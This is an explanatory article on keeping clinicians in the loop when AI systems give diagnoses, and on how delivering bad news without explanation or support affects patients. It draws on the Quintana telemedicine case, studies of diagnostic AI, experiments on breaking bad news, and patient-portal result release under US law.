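# Keeping humans in the loop for life-changing medical decisions, and the harm of AI diagnoses delivered without explanation

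## What does a human in the loop do when a diagnosis is made?

Keeping a human in the loop means arranging work so that a person must act before an automated output takes effect. In medicine, the output may be a diagnosis (what illness a person has) or a prognosis (how it is likely to go). Software now produces both, and people disagree about whether its results should have to go through a clinician before reaching the patient. They disagree partly because a clinician does several different things at that point. A 2019 case in California shows how easily some of those things can be done without the others, although it didn't involve AI.

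In March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to the Kaiser Permanente Medical Center in Fremont. It was his third hospital visit in 15 days, and his family knew that his health was failing, Advisory Board (2019) reported. While his wife and daughter were briefly at home, a machine with a video screen rolled into his room in intensive care. A doctor on the screen discussed the results of a lung scan with Quintana and his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm. The doctor told them there was "no lung left", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robot tells California man he's dying; hospital defends telemedicine*. When Wilharm raised hospice care at home, the doctor doubted that Quintana would get home. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear and the machine could not reach the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to him.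 He died the next day, according to CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*.

The family did not dispute the prognosis. His daughter Catherine told reporters that she had no objection to video for ordinary news, but that news of this kind "should be done by a human being and not a machine". Wilharm complained that "there was no compassion". A Kaiser vice president expressed regret at falling short of the family's expectations, and said that the video visit followed earlier visits in person and did not deliver the first diagnosis. MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) reported that a hospital spokesperson rejected the word "robot" because the machine carried a live conversation with a physician and gave a small hospital a critical care specialist at any hour. Kaiser's policy was to have a nurse or doctor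 in the room, but accounts differ on whether one was there. MPR News relayed a CNN report that a nurse came in and stayed silent, while Krasniansky wrote in *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* that the hospital allegedly provided nobody.

Doctors disagreed about the video link. The president of the American Medical Association called it the "last choice" for difficult news. Steven Pantilat, a palliative care chief in San Francisco, replied that video meetings can be warm and that plenty of bedside conversations lack empathy. Whoever is right, a rule requiring a human decision would have changed nothing in Quintana's case, because a physician made the judgment, which was correct, and a physician delivered the news.

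### Five jobs

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law uses human oversight, argues that policymakers who require a human rarely specify what the human is for. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether adding the person worked. The study lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. When a patient is waiting for a diagnosis, the human has five main jobs: deciding, checking the machine, explaining, supporting the patient, and answering for the result.

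Deciding means settling on the diagnosis or what to do about it. Much medical software leaves this to the clinician. Clinical decision support software, for instance, gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient, and the clinician is free to ignore it.

Checking is different because the clinician starts from the machine's answer and looks for reasons to reject it. Crootof and colleagues distinguish factual errors from answers that are sound in general but wrong for a particular patient. Their example is a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it. According to *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), clinicians must be able to understand a recommendation's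 rationale, recognize an unreliable prediction and override it. They can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it, or through under-reliance, which means ignoring or only partly following correct advice.

Human review can also greatly reduce a system's errors and still leave too many. Michigan once used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of the accusations were wrong when no human had reviewed the case, compared with 44% when one had.

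Explaining a diagnosis means giving the reasons for it and telling the patient what the disease is, how sure anyone can be, and what happens next. Patients can question a clinician and get an answer fitted to what they already know. But a clinician who doesn't know how the software reached its output can only rationalize it after the fact, as Crootof and colleagues point out. Software can now attempt to explain diagnoses too, since large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from text and can write explanations and advice in ordinary language.

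Supporting the patient means noticing distress, staying to answer questions and arranging the next step. For grave illness, clinicians have a structured form of this support called the serious illness conversation, in which they talk with a patient about prognosis, goals and wishes for care. Delivery is unsupported when a patient receives a diagnosis or prognosis with nobody there to explain it, answer questions or arrange what follows. This can happen without AI, for example when patients read test results on a patient portal, a website or app that shows them their own records, before a clinician has called.

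Answering for the result means being the person whom the patient, a court or a licensing board can hold to account. Crootof and colleagues think this is fair when the human has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. When the human lacks these, they use a borrowed term, "liability sponge", for someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not have changed. The prospect of blame also changes how people check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed every AI-drafted report in full because they felt that the possible consequences for patients ruled out selective checks, even though only one minor concern arose in 24 cases.

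One clinician may do all five jobs, or an institution may divide them. In Fremont, the doctor on the screen decided and began to explain. The granddaughter had to finish explaining, and according to the family, nobody provided support. The hospital answered for it afterwards in statements to the press.

### Three arrangements

Hospitals can involve a clinician at different points in an AI-assisted decision, and the strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each case. Decision2Care, the experimental system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), proposes orders for a patient from a fixed set of options. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can then approve, modify or reject each order. Its developers have evaluated it only on past cases, so it is not yet known how often clinicians would change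 an order.

In a looser arrangement, the AI proceeds while a person watches and can step in. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's chatbot AMIE worked this way at a Boston clinic in 2025. One hundred patients typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and at the end of the chat AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible. A physician, out of the patient's sight, followed each chat live over a shared screen and had instructions to interrupt if anyone was in danger, the AI caused marked distress, the advice could do harm, or the patient asked to stop.

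None of the supervisors had to stop a chat. They spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as a future one. The supervising physician also stayed on the call after every chat to answer concerns and correct errors, and so did some of the explaining and supporting as well. This helped because the clinicians who later saw these patients did not always know what AMIE had told them. In 16 of 60 surveys, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or its summary beforehand. Some writers call this sort of monitoring "human on the loop", and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) links that phrase to low-risk systems. Brodeur and colleagues used such monitoring for work they considered high stakes, and it required one physician for every conversation.

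In the loosest arrangement, called autonomous AI, a system's output takes effect or reaches the patient without a clinician reviewing the case. The standard example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. A doctor uploads photographs of the retinas, and if they are clear enough, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first device on the market to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Patients who test positive soon see a specialist, but those who test negative may go a year before anyone checks their eyes again.

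US billing codes make a similar distinction. In the American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), "augmentative" software produces findings that a physician must still interpret, while "autonomous" software reaches conclusions without a physician's concurrent involvement. The panel that maintains the codes revised the categories in May 2026 to clarify the boundaries, according to the association's *CPT Appendix S* page.

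These arrangements specify who must act before the AI's output counts, but not who, if anyone, does most of the five jobs. A hospital doctor could approve every AI diagnosis without ever speaking to a patient, while a nurse in a screening clinic could sit down with each person who gets a result the AI issued on its own.

### How capable the software is

The most familiar argument for a human check, that machines diagnose poorly, is now much weaker. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared diagnoses in 150 primary care cases. The first choice of Doctorina, a specialized medical AI, matched the reference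 diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for physicians. Four general-purpose language models, which reviewers scored separately, reached between 66.7% and 78.7%. When matches with the reference list's alternative diagnoses also counted, the physicians reached 85.0% and Doctorina 97.3%.

The only direct comparison here that used real patients had a closer result, and it tested older software, AMIE running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Reviewers who did not know which list was AMIE's found no significant difference between its possible diagnoses and those of the clinicians, who had seen the patients and could read AMIE's transcript. The reviewers rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and more cost-effective.

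A high score on a controlled test does not establish how well a system will perform in a working clinic, and few trials have yet settled that question. Better accuracy matters for making and checking a diagnosis, but it would not have put anyone at Quintana's bedside.

### How to read the studies

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to groups, for example doctors who see an AI's advice and doctors who do not. Because assignment doesn't depend on age, skill or severity of illness, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference between them probably comes from the thing being tested. Brodeur and colleagues instead ran a single-arm study, in which every patient used AMIE. The patients viewed AI more favorably afterwards, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of that change came from AMIE and how much from the attentive physician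 on the call.

Studies usually report a 95% confidence interval beside the main result, as a guide to how far chance could have moved it. Doctorina led the physicians by 25 percentage points, with an interval from 17.7 to 32.7. The data are reasonably compatible with any lead in that range, but not with a lead of zero.

In a vignette experiment, people react to an imagined or filmed consultation. Researchers can keep the script the same, change only the doctor's manner, and randomly assign participants to a version, so they can attribute any difference in reactions to the doctor's manner. But because the participants are not reacting to their own illness, their answers are a better guide to the direction of a first reaction than to how badly, or for how long, a real patient would suffer.

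Other studies compare groups that researchers did not assign, and often report an adjusted odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 20 of 100 patients who read a result alone become more worried, compared with 10 of 100 who hear it from a doctor. The odds are 20/80 (0.25) and 10/90 (about 0.11), and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Twice as many patients became more worried in this example, but the ratio is easily misread as "2.25 times as many". The distortion grows as the outcome becomes more common. If 80 and 60 of every 100 patients had become more worried, the odds ratio would be about 2.7, though worry was only a third more common.

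"Adjusted" means the researchers used a statistical model to account for other differences between the groups, such as age or severity of illness. They can adjust only for differences that someone recorded. If anxious people tend to open their results sooner, and no one measured their anxiety beforehand, reading results alone will look more harmful than it is.

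## Does bad news do more harm when it is delivered without empathy or support?

A grave diagnosis can hurt a patient in three ways: the news itself may be terrible, the person who delivers it may be cold or confusing, and the patient may have nobody to turn to afterwards. Ernest Quintana's family accepted the news and complained about the delivery and the lack of support. Hospitals can do little about the news, but they can change how staff deliver it and who stays with the patient, so it matters how much of the harm comes from each.

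Few studies separate the effects of the news itself, the way it is delivered, and the support that follows. National cancer registers show what happened to people in the weeks after a diagnosis, but do not record how they were told. Vignette experiments with filmed consultations isolate the effect of delivery. The evidence on support is indirect, and comes from genetic testing, where counseling is routine, and from the pandemic, when many patients were isolated. In all of this research a person delivered the news, so applying it to AI means assuming that patients react to a program's words much as they do to a doctor's.

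### Deaths in the weeks after a diagnosis

Fang and colleagues (2012), in *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis*, studied about six million Swedes between 1991 and 2006. In the first week after a cancer diagnosis, patients died by suicide at 12.6 times the rate of people without cancer (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 17.8), and from heart and circulatory disease at 5.6 times the rate. Both risks then fell quickly. Over the whole first year, patients died by suicide at 3.1 times the rate of people without cancer.

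Suicide in that first week was still rare, with 29 deaths over the 16 years, or about one in every 21,000 people diagnosed. Cardiovascular deaths were much more common, at 1,318, or roughly one in 450. The researchers also compared each patient who died with the same patient at another time, because people who get cancer might already have been more prone to suicide or heart disease. The results were similar.

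*Suicide, other externally caused injuries, and cardiovascular disease* (Kurisu, Fujimori and colleagues, 2022) later found the same pattern in Japan. It followed 1.07 million people diagnosed with cancer in 2016 and compared their deaths with the number expected among people of the same age and sex. In the first month, suicides were 4.4 times the expected number and cardiovascular deaths were 2.4 times. By the second year, the ratios had dropped to 1.3 and 1.07. *Suicide after a Diagnosis of Cancer* (Michalek, Caetano dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of suicide in Poland was also highest in the first six months.

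The risk of suicide is higher when the news is worse. In the Japanese data, patients whose cancer had spread to other organs were 2.4 times as likely to die by suicide as those with a localized tumor, after adjustment for age, sex and type of cancer. For pancreatic cancer, one of the deadliest, suicides in the first six months were more than nine times the expected number in one set of figures from the review *Suicide Risk and Associated Factors in Patients with Pancreatic Cancer*. For prostate cancer, Fall, Fang and colleagues (2009), in *Immediate Risk for Cardiovascular Events and Suicide Following a Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, found raised risks among Swedish men. But in American records Fang and Keating, in *Immediate Risk of Suicide and Cardiovascular Death After a Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, no longer found the increase once a blood test for the disease was in wide use. Screening finds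 many early cancers, so the diagnosis had probably become less frightening on average. These findings fit the idea that the content of the news drives much of the risk, although people with advanced cancer also have more pain and disability.

The cardiovascular deaths are harder to blame on the news. Among older people with cancer, the risk of heart attacks and strokes caused by clots starts to rise about five months before the diagnosis and peaks in the month before it, when they have not yet been told they have cancer. Cancer can itself make blood clot more easily, and a hospital treating a heart attack may find a tumor. Some of the people who died in the week after their diagnosis were surely very ill already.

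Mental illness also starts to rise before a cancer diagnosis. Lu, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical diagnosis of mental disorders immediately before and after cancer diagnosis*, compared 304,118 Swedish cancer patients with ten times as many people without cancer. The patients' rate of new mental disorders began to rise ten months before the diagnosis, reached 6.7 times the comparison group's rate in the week after it, and then fell steeply. Symptoms, tests and waiting evidently cause some of the harm. The sharp peak suggests that learning the diagnosis adds much more, though patients also see more doctors that week, so their disorders are more likely to be recorded. In Denmark, *Incident mental disorders following cancer* reported that cancer patients developed new mental disorders at 2.3 times the rate of similar people without cancer, and that their rate was still higher after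 ten years.

These figures compare cancer patients with people who did not have cancer. A doctor must choose between telling and not telling a patient who has cancer, so the figures are not a reason to withhold a diagnosis.

### How much the doctor's manner matters

Researchers cannot ethically assign real patients to an unkind doctor, so they use actors. In *Effects of patient-centered communication on anxiety, negative affect, and trust* (2017), Zwingmann, Baile and colleagues tested two films in which an oncologist tells a woman that she has lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The films last about six minutes each and differ only in how the oncologist responds to her. The researchers randomly assigned 98 people with cancer and 92 without it to watch one of them, according to HealthDay's *Doctor communication style key during bad-news encounters* (2017). Anxiety and other negative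 feelings rose substantially in both groups, but those who watched the more empathic oncologist reported less anxiety and more trust in him.

Kühne, Fauth and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, showed the same two films to 65 people who had or had had cancer. They also made a matching pair in which a psychotherapist diagnoses depression, and showed those to 71 people with depression or another mental disorder. The results below compare the two styles, with both diagnoses combined.

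| Outcome | Empathic film | Unempathic film | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner's empathy, scale of 1 to 4 | 2.62 | 2.26 | Yes |
| Practitioner's communication skills, 1 to 4 | 2.76 | 2.48 | Yes |
| Trust in the practitioner, 1 to 4 | 2.85 | 2.58 | Yes |
| Rise in negative feelings, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Fall in positive feelings, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | No |
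| Information recalled correctly | 67.9% | 71.9% | No |

The manner of delivery made a modest difference, mostly to what people thought of the practitioner. It had no measurable effect on their positive feelings or on how much they remembered. The diagnosis seems to have mattered more. Negative feelings rose by 0.71 points among those who watched a cancer diagnosis and by 0.06 among those who watched a depression diagnosis. That comparison is less reliable, because the two pairs of films had different actors and the cancer group found theirs more engaging.

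It is unclear whether a doctor's kindness helps or hinders people in remembering what the doctor says. Kühne and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogarty's team in which an empathic oncologist left women less anxious, but they recalled what the doctor had said slightly less accurately. In another experiment they cite, students remembered more after watching an oncologist who inspired trust.

Other experimenters measured physical reactions as well as people's reports. Van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, reviewed 18 studies, two of which tracked healthy women while they watched a doctor tell a patient that her cancer was incurable. Sep's team in the Netherlands measured skin conductance in 50 women, which rises with stress because sweat helps skin conduct electricity. Conductance jumped when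 the doctor said there was no cure. For the rest of the consultation, half the women saw a doctor who added reassurance and promised continued support. Their conductance fell faster than the other women's, and they remembered more.

Danzi's team ran a similar study in Italy with 60 women, using small variations in the time between heartbeats to gauge the balance between the nerves that rouse the body and those that calm it. The women who saw the supportive doctor thought the doctor kinder but remembered no more than the others. The heart measurements were hard to interpret. Women who saw the plainer version later had higher readings for both rousing and calming activity. But when the doctor announced that the cancer was incurable, only the women assigned to the plainer version showed a stress response, although both groups had watched the same thing up to that point. The doctor's manner differed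 only afterwards, so it cannot explain that response, and chance must account for some of what the heart measurements picked up.

In one experiment in the review, van Vliet's team showed 104 women, about half of whom had had breast cancer, versions of a consultation that separately varied whether the doctor gave survival figures and whether the doctor promised to stand by the patient. The promise reduced anxiety and uncertainty. The figures reduced uncertainty but did not change anxiety on average, though women who habitually look for detailed information reacted worse to them than other women did. The women did best when the doctor gave both. When Mori's team tested figures alone on 105 Japanese women after breast cancer surgery, anxiety again stayed the same, and apparent gains in certainty and satisfaction disappeared after statistical adjustment.

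Results from real consultations are similar but weaker. For *Association of perceived physician communication style with patient satisfaction* (2003), Zachariae, Pedersen and colleagues gave questionnaires to 454 patients before and after a visit to a Danish cancer clinic. Distress fell more among patients who found the doctor empathic, but empathy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much distress changed. The cause could also run either way, since patients who leave feeling better may rate the doctor as more empathic.

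The Danish doctors were poor judges of their own performance. How much they thought they had attended to a patient's feelings was unrelated to the patient's satisfaction or change in distress. They overestimated satisfaction with the personal contact in 21% of patients whose treatment could only relieve symptoms, compared with 9% of those in curative treatment. A hospital that wants to know how well its staff break bad news would do better to ask the patients.

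### Telling patients a prognosis

About half of patients with advanced cancer do not know their prognosis, according to van der Velden and colleagues, although the vast majority want to. Oncologists hold back partly because they fear destroying hope, causing psychological harm or damaging their relationship with the patient. Thirteen of the 18 reviewed studies examined what happens when oncologists tell patients their prognosis.

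The clearest benefit of discussing a prognosis is that patients understand more. All five studies that measured understanding found it was better among patients who had discussed their prognosis, although two of the studies shared some patients. In the largest, Enzinger's team interviewed 590 people whose metastatic cancer had got worse despite chemotherapy. Those who said their doctor had given them an estimate of life expectancy were much less likely to overestimate their survival by two years or more. They were no more likely to be sad, worried or unhappy with their doctor.

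That is reassuring, but it does not rule out harm. For major depression, the 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio ran from 0.83 to 4.14, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of depression among patients who had an estimate to odds about four times as high. Many patients in the study had no depressive or anxiety disorder, and a larger study might detect an effect that this one missed.

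Cripe's team studied 86 men with advanced cancer at one American center and got mixed results. Men who said they had discussed their life expectancy fully had fewer symptoms of depression than men who reported a brief discussion or none. When the team used the oncologists' reports instead, the extent of the discussion made no overall difference to depression or anxiety. But among men whose oncologist reported a full discussion, those who thought their outlook was worse were also more anxious. There was no such link among men whose oncologist reported little or no discussion. A full discussion may have made a poor outlook harder to put aside, or anxious men may have asked more questions and so had longer talks. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and Van der Velden and colleagues rated its quality as relatively low.

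Smaller studies have had mixed results. Among 140 American women with metastatic breast cancer, those who had more often talked about their prognosis had fewer depressive symptoms and were no more anxious. In Austria, 50 patients with advanced lung cancer chose how much to hear, and those who asked for cure rates or survival estimates were more distressed afterwards than those who declined. However, these groups were self-selected, and they did not differ in anxiety, confusion or satisfaction.

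There is less evidence that discussing a poor prognosis harms the relationship between doctor and patient. Fenton's team recorded visits by 265 patients with advanced cancer and coded how fully the doctor discussed the prognosis. Patients' trust in the relationship was no different a week later. Three months later, it had grown on one of two measures among patients whose doctors had discussed the prognosis more fully.

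A doctor who withholds a prognosis to protect the patient assumes that telling will do lasting harm and that silence will prevent it. The first assumption looks weak. Hearing that an illness is incurable causes immediate stress, as the skin-conductance experiment showed, but most studies that looked at mood later on found no difference or a better mood among those who knew. The second assumption looks weaker still, because patients can find out anyway. Van der Velden and colleagues cite work by Yun's team in which patients who found out by chance, or from their own decline, that they were dying reported a lower quality of life than those whom someone had told. In *Initial assessments by psycho-oncologists*, which covers patients referred by hospitals for psychological care, 39% of those unaware of their treatment prognosis had a current mental disorder, compared with 29% of those who knew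 it. These figures don't show that ignorance made anyone ill, but they don't support the idea that it protects people either.

Failing to discuss a prognosis can also cause practical harm. In a study of 232 older Americans with advanced cancer, those whose records mentioned a discussion of prognosis were far more likely to have talked about whether they wanted life-sustaining treatment. Patients who expect to live for years may accept treatment they would refuse if they knew they had only months left.

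Some specialists still defend withholding bad news to protect patients, and some patients would rather not know. Van der Velden and colleagues accept this and recommend disclosure only to patients who want to hear the news. The doctor therefore has to ask first, and asking is already part of how the news is delivered.

The review also covers how to explain a prognosis to patients who want one. Kiely's team asked 505 people, most of whom had had cancer, to compare two ways of explaining survival. One gave the median, the time by which half of similar patients have died, and the other gave a best, a typical and a worst case. The three cases made sense to 93%, compared with 76% for the median, and 68% thought they conveyed hope, compared with 44%. Fewer people found the three cases upsetting. In Robinson's recordings of 141 patients with advanced cancer, patients tended to overestimate their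 chance of cure, but their views were closer to their oncologist's when the oncologist had made at least one pessimistic remark about the future. Optimistic and uncertain remarks made no difference.

Hagerty's team asked 126 Australians with incurable cancer which behavior took away hope. The most common answer, from 91%, was a doctor who seemed nervous or uncomfortable. Large majorities also disliked euphemisms and doctors who told the family first. Patients split almost evenly on survival statistics, which about a third found hopeful, a third found discouraging and the rest felt neutral about, so no single script for giving numbers will suit all of them.

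### Counseling and company afterwards

Even the unempathic doctor in these films was a person who had come to talk, and the viewers had no illness to face alone afterward. People who chose genetic testing to learn about their future health are an example of patients who received grave news with planned support.

Huntington's disease is an inherited, incurable brain disease, and a test can tell healthy adults whether they carry the gene that causes it. Clinics normally spread the process over several visits, with counseling beforehand, the result in person, and follow-up. A worldwide survey of test centers, published in 1999, found that 44 of 4,527 people tested, about 1%, later attempted suicide, died by suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. The five who died by suicide all had signs of the disease already. Serious harm was uncommon even after news this bad, but the people tested had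 chosen to know, and those who felt unable to cope may have stayed away.

The REVEAL trials tested the effects of milder news more rigorously. The news was whether a person carried a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. The first large report, in 2009, covered 162 adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. All received genetic counseling, and the researchers randomly assigned them to learn their result or not. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, carriers of the variant were more distressed about it than non-carriers, and people who had been distressed before the test were more likely to have emotional difficulties afterwards.

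Everyone in that trial had counseling, so it shows that people can take such news well with support, but not that the support was the reason. A later REVEAL trial, published in 2015, came closer to testing this by randomly assigning 343 adults to the standard counseling or to shortened versions. A year later, people who had the shortened version from a genetic counselor were no more anxious or depressed than those who had the standard one. So counseling can be shortened, at least for volunteers who want to know a risk and don't have severe anxiety or depression. But everyone in the trial had someone to explain the result, and a raised risk of a disease decades away is a much smaller shock than a terminal illness.

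Patients lost support during the pandemic. Kurisu, Fujimori and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide risk among individuals diagnosed with cancer*, compared Japanese patients diagnosed between April and June 2020, just after the government declared an emergency, with those diagnosed over the previous four years. The later group's risk of suicide in the six months after diagnosis was 1.3 times as high, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.63. The comparison adjusted for patients' age, sex, home region and how far their cancer had spread.

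The researchers suggest loneliness and isolation as a cause, which is plausible, but their data could not test it. They had no information on who lived alone, who had a previous mental disorder or how patients heard the news. Fear of the virus may also have affected people with cancer more than others. The estimate rests on 77 suicides. The study gives reason to worry about patients who have nobody around them, but it is weak evidence of how much harm isolation does.

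### The SPIKES protocol

Doctors have turned much of the delivery of bad news into a routine. The best-known version, SPIKES, appeared in 2000. *Differences in the Communication of Cancer Diagnoses by Different Health Professionals* (Ruiz Sancho, Pérez Nieto and colleagues, 2024) describes its six steps.

1. Setting: find a quiet place and allow enough time.
2. Perception: ask what the patient already knows and expects.
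3. Invitation: ask how much the patient wants to hear.
4. Knowledge: give the diagnosis, the prognosis and what they mean, in plain language.
5. Emotions: recognize the patient's reaction and respond to it with empathy.
6. Strategy and summary: set out the plan, check that the patient has understood, and encourage shared decisions.

The second and third steps come before any news, so the doctor can find out whether the patient would rather not hear numbers. The last step gives the patient some of the support they need, because they go home knowing what happens next.

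The steps in SPIKES are sensible, and experiments support some of them. For example, reassurance calmed the viewers in most of the filmed consultations. But a test of SPIKES itself would have to compare patients whose doctors follow it with similar patients whose doctors do not, and Ruiz Sancho and colleagues present no such comparison. They report that oncologists have described the protocol as practical and easy to understand, and that medical trainers use it more than any other, but neither fact shows that patients do better.

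Their own survey is more useful for showing what doctors leave out. They asked 177 Spanish cancer patients how their doctor had delivered the diagnosis. Patients rated doctors highest on privacy and time, and lowest on asking what patients already knew, asking what they wanted to know, and helping them with their feelings. Oncologists scored better than other specialists on asking questions beforehand, but other specialists had broken the news to about four in five patients. The comparison between types of doctor is shaky because only 20 patients had heard the news from an oncologist and 12 from a general practitioner.

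Patients who were more satisfied with how their oncologist usually communicated also had less anxiety and depression and rated their quality of life higher. The survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot show that communication caused these differences, although the researchers describe them as an impact of communication. Depressed patients may judge their doctors more harshly. The statistical models, which also included factors such as sex, education and prognosis, explained 2.5% to 15.1% of the variation in these outcomes.

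### How long the effect of a cold delivery lasts

Kühne and colleagues measured feelings as soon as the film ended. Sep's and Danzi's teams took their readings during the film, and Zachariae and colleagues collected their second questionnaire after the same clinic visit. None of these studies shows whether a patient who hears a diagnosis from a brusque doctor is still worse off a month later. Researchers who followed patients for longer mostly compared those who had heard a prognosis with those who had not, and recorded little about how it was delivered.

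The volunteers are another reason for caution. All 110 women in the two experiments on bodily stress were healthy, with no history of cancer, and 84% of the people in Kühne's study were women. Because the illness in the film is not the viewer's own, the doctor's manner could matter more or less to viewers than to a real patient.

The experiments show that a few sentences of reassurance can reduce anxiety and increase trust when someone hears bad news, with almost no extra effort. The evidence that a cold delivery causes lasting psychological injury is much weaker. A patient can still reasonably object to a cold delivery, as Quintana's family did, without having to show that it caused a disorder.

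## What happens when patients read a serious result before anyone explains it?

When a hospital posts a biopsy report to its patient portal as soon as the laboratory finishes it, the patient may read it with nobody to ask. In Fremont, the doctor on the screen was at least there to answer questions. Many US hospitals have released results this way since 2021, which makes portals the largest real-world test of giving patients results without support. Most of these results came from pathologists, radiologists and laboratories, not AI. The same people made and checked decisions as before, and the only change was that explanation and support came later or not at all.

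Patients' reactions are therefore only a partial guide to how people would respond to a diagnosis from an AI with nobody there to explain it. Because nobody randomly assigned patients to read their results alone, the evidence comes mostly from surveys in which people describe their own worry and understanding.

### What the law requires

Until 2021, American hospitals decided which results to post and when. Many held back those that patients might misread or find distressing, such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies for suspected cancer, according to *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023). The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, prohibited "information blocking", or unreasonable interference with access to electronic health records. The rules took effect for hospitals and doctors on April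 5, 2021. Earlier research cited in the paper found that, after the change, patients viewed four times as many results before hearing from a clinician and sent clinicians twice as many messages in the six hours after viewing a result.

The federal rules on releasing test results come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals need not post results unprompted, but they must respond promptly once a patient asks, according to ONC's *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021). Many accounts overstate the law by describing it as an order to publish every result at once.

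In practice, that leaves hospitals little room to wait. ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021) gives examples of what would probably count as interference. One is a policy of holding laboratory results for any length of time so that a doctor can review them or tell the patient personally. Another is a portal that does not show a result the hospital already has when the patient logs in. Hospitals found it simplest to release everything to everyone. Bell, Pipito and colleagues (2026) call this a choice, not a legal duty, in *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, it may be the only choice for a hospital whose software cannot release a result promptly on request.

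Doctors can withhold a result to prevent harm, but only after judging the risk to a particular patient. ONC's *Would the Preventing Harm Exception cover a “blanket” several day delay* (2021) limits this to cases where withholding would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety. A doctor who feared that a patient might attempt suicide could presumably use the exception, but one who expected only fear and lost sleep could not. In October 2025, a month after ONC signaled stricter enforcement, AMGA, a trade group for medical practices, asked it to also count emotional harm, as TechTarget's *Do information blocking, test result rules hurt patients?* reported.

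### Learning of cancer from the portal

Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses*, surveyed people who had received a cancer diagnosis at UT Southwestern, an academic medical center in Dallas, between 2019 and 2023. Of the 2,412 who replied, 1,923 had learned of their diagnosis from their clinical team, at a visit or by telephone, and 170 from the patient portal. The paper gives these as 84% and 7%, but 1,923 is only 80% of 2,412, so the percentages must leave out about 120 people who did not answer that question.

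The 7% probably understates how often this happens now, because it includes more than two years of diagnoses from before the release rules took effect. Among 361 people whose cancer had returned, 27% learned of it from the portal, according to AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access*.

Of the patients who first learned from the portal that they had cancer, 71% were at home, 59% were alone and 48% searched the internet for more information. Not all 170 seem to have answered every question, since AuntMinnie reports the 72 who received imaging results with the diagnosis as 45%, which implies about 160 answers. The 59% who were alone are therefore fewer than about 100 people, and chance could easily have moved that percentage by seven points in either direction.

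Many patients waited days for an explanation. Only 14% had discussed the result with their clinical team within a day, 45% within three days and 78% within a week. People who get the news by telephone may also be alone, but they are talking to a clinician.

When the researchers asked how people would want to learn of a new or returning cancer, 75% chose a clinician and 23% the portal. But among patients who had already learned from the portal, 54% chose it again and 42% preferred a clinician. The experience may be less bad than other patients imagine, or the patients who looked there first may have already liked the portal.

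Only 17% of the people invited took part, and they were older and more often male, white and married than those who didn't. The survey went out in January 2025, so it also missed any patients who had died by then, including those who had received the worst news.

### Why another survey found almost everyone in favor

In 2022, Steitz and colleagues surveyed 8,139 patient portal users at four academic medical centers, including UT Southwestern. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted to keep receiving results as soon as they were ready, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among people whose own results were abnormal, 95.3% wanted the same.

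Of the 5,473 people who reported their level of worry, 7.5% felt more worried after seeing a result and 45.9% felt less worried. Extra worry was more common when the result was not normal (16.5%) than when it was normal (5.0%). These two percentages are based on 2,442 and 5,918 answers, which together exceed the number of people in the survey. The researchers seem to have counted people once for each type of test, so someone with an abnormal scan and an abnormal blood test appears twice. About a third of the "not normal" group had answered "other" or "unknown", so worry after a clearly abnormal result may have been more common than 16.5%.

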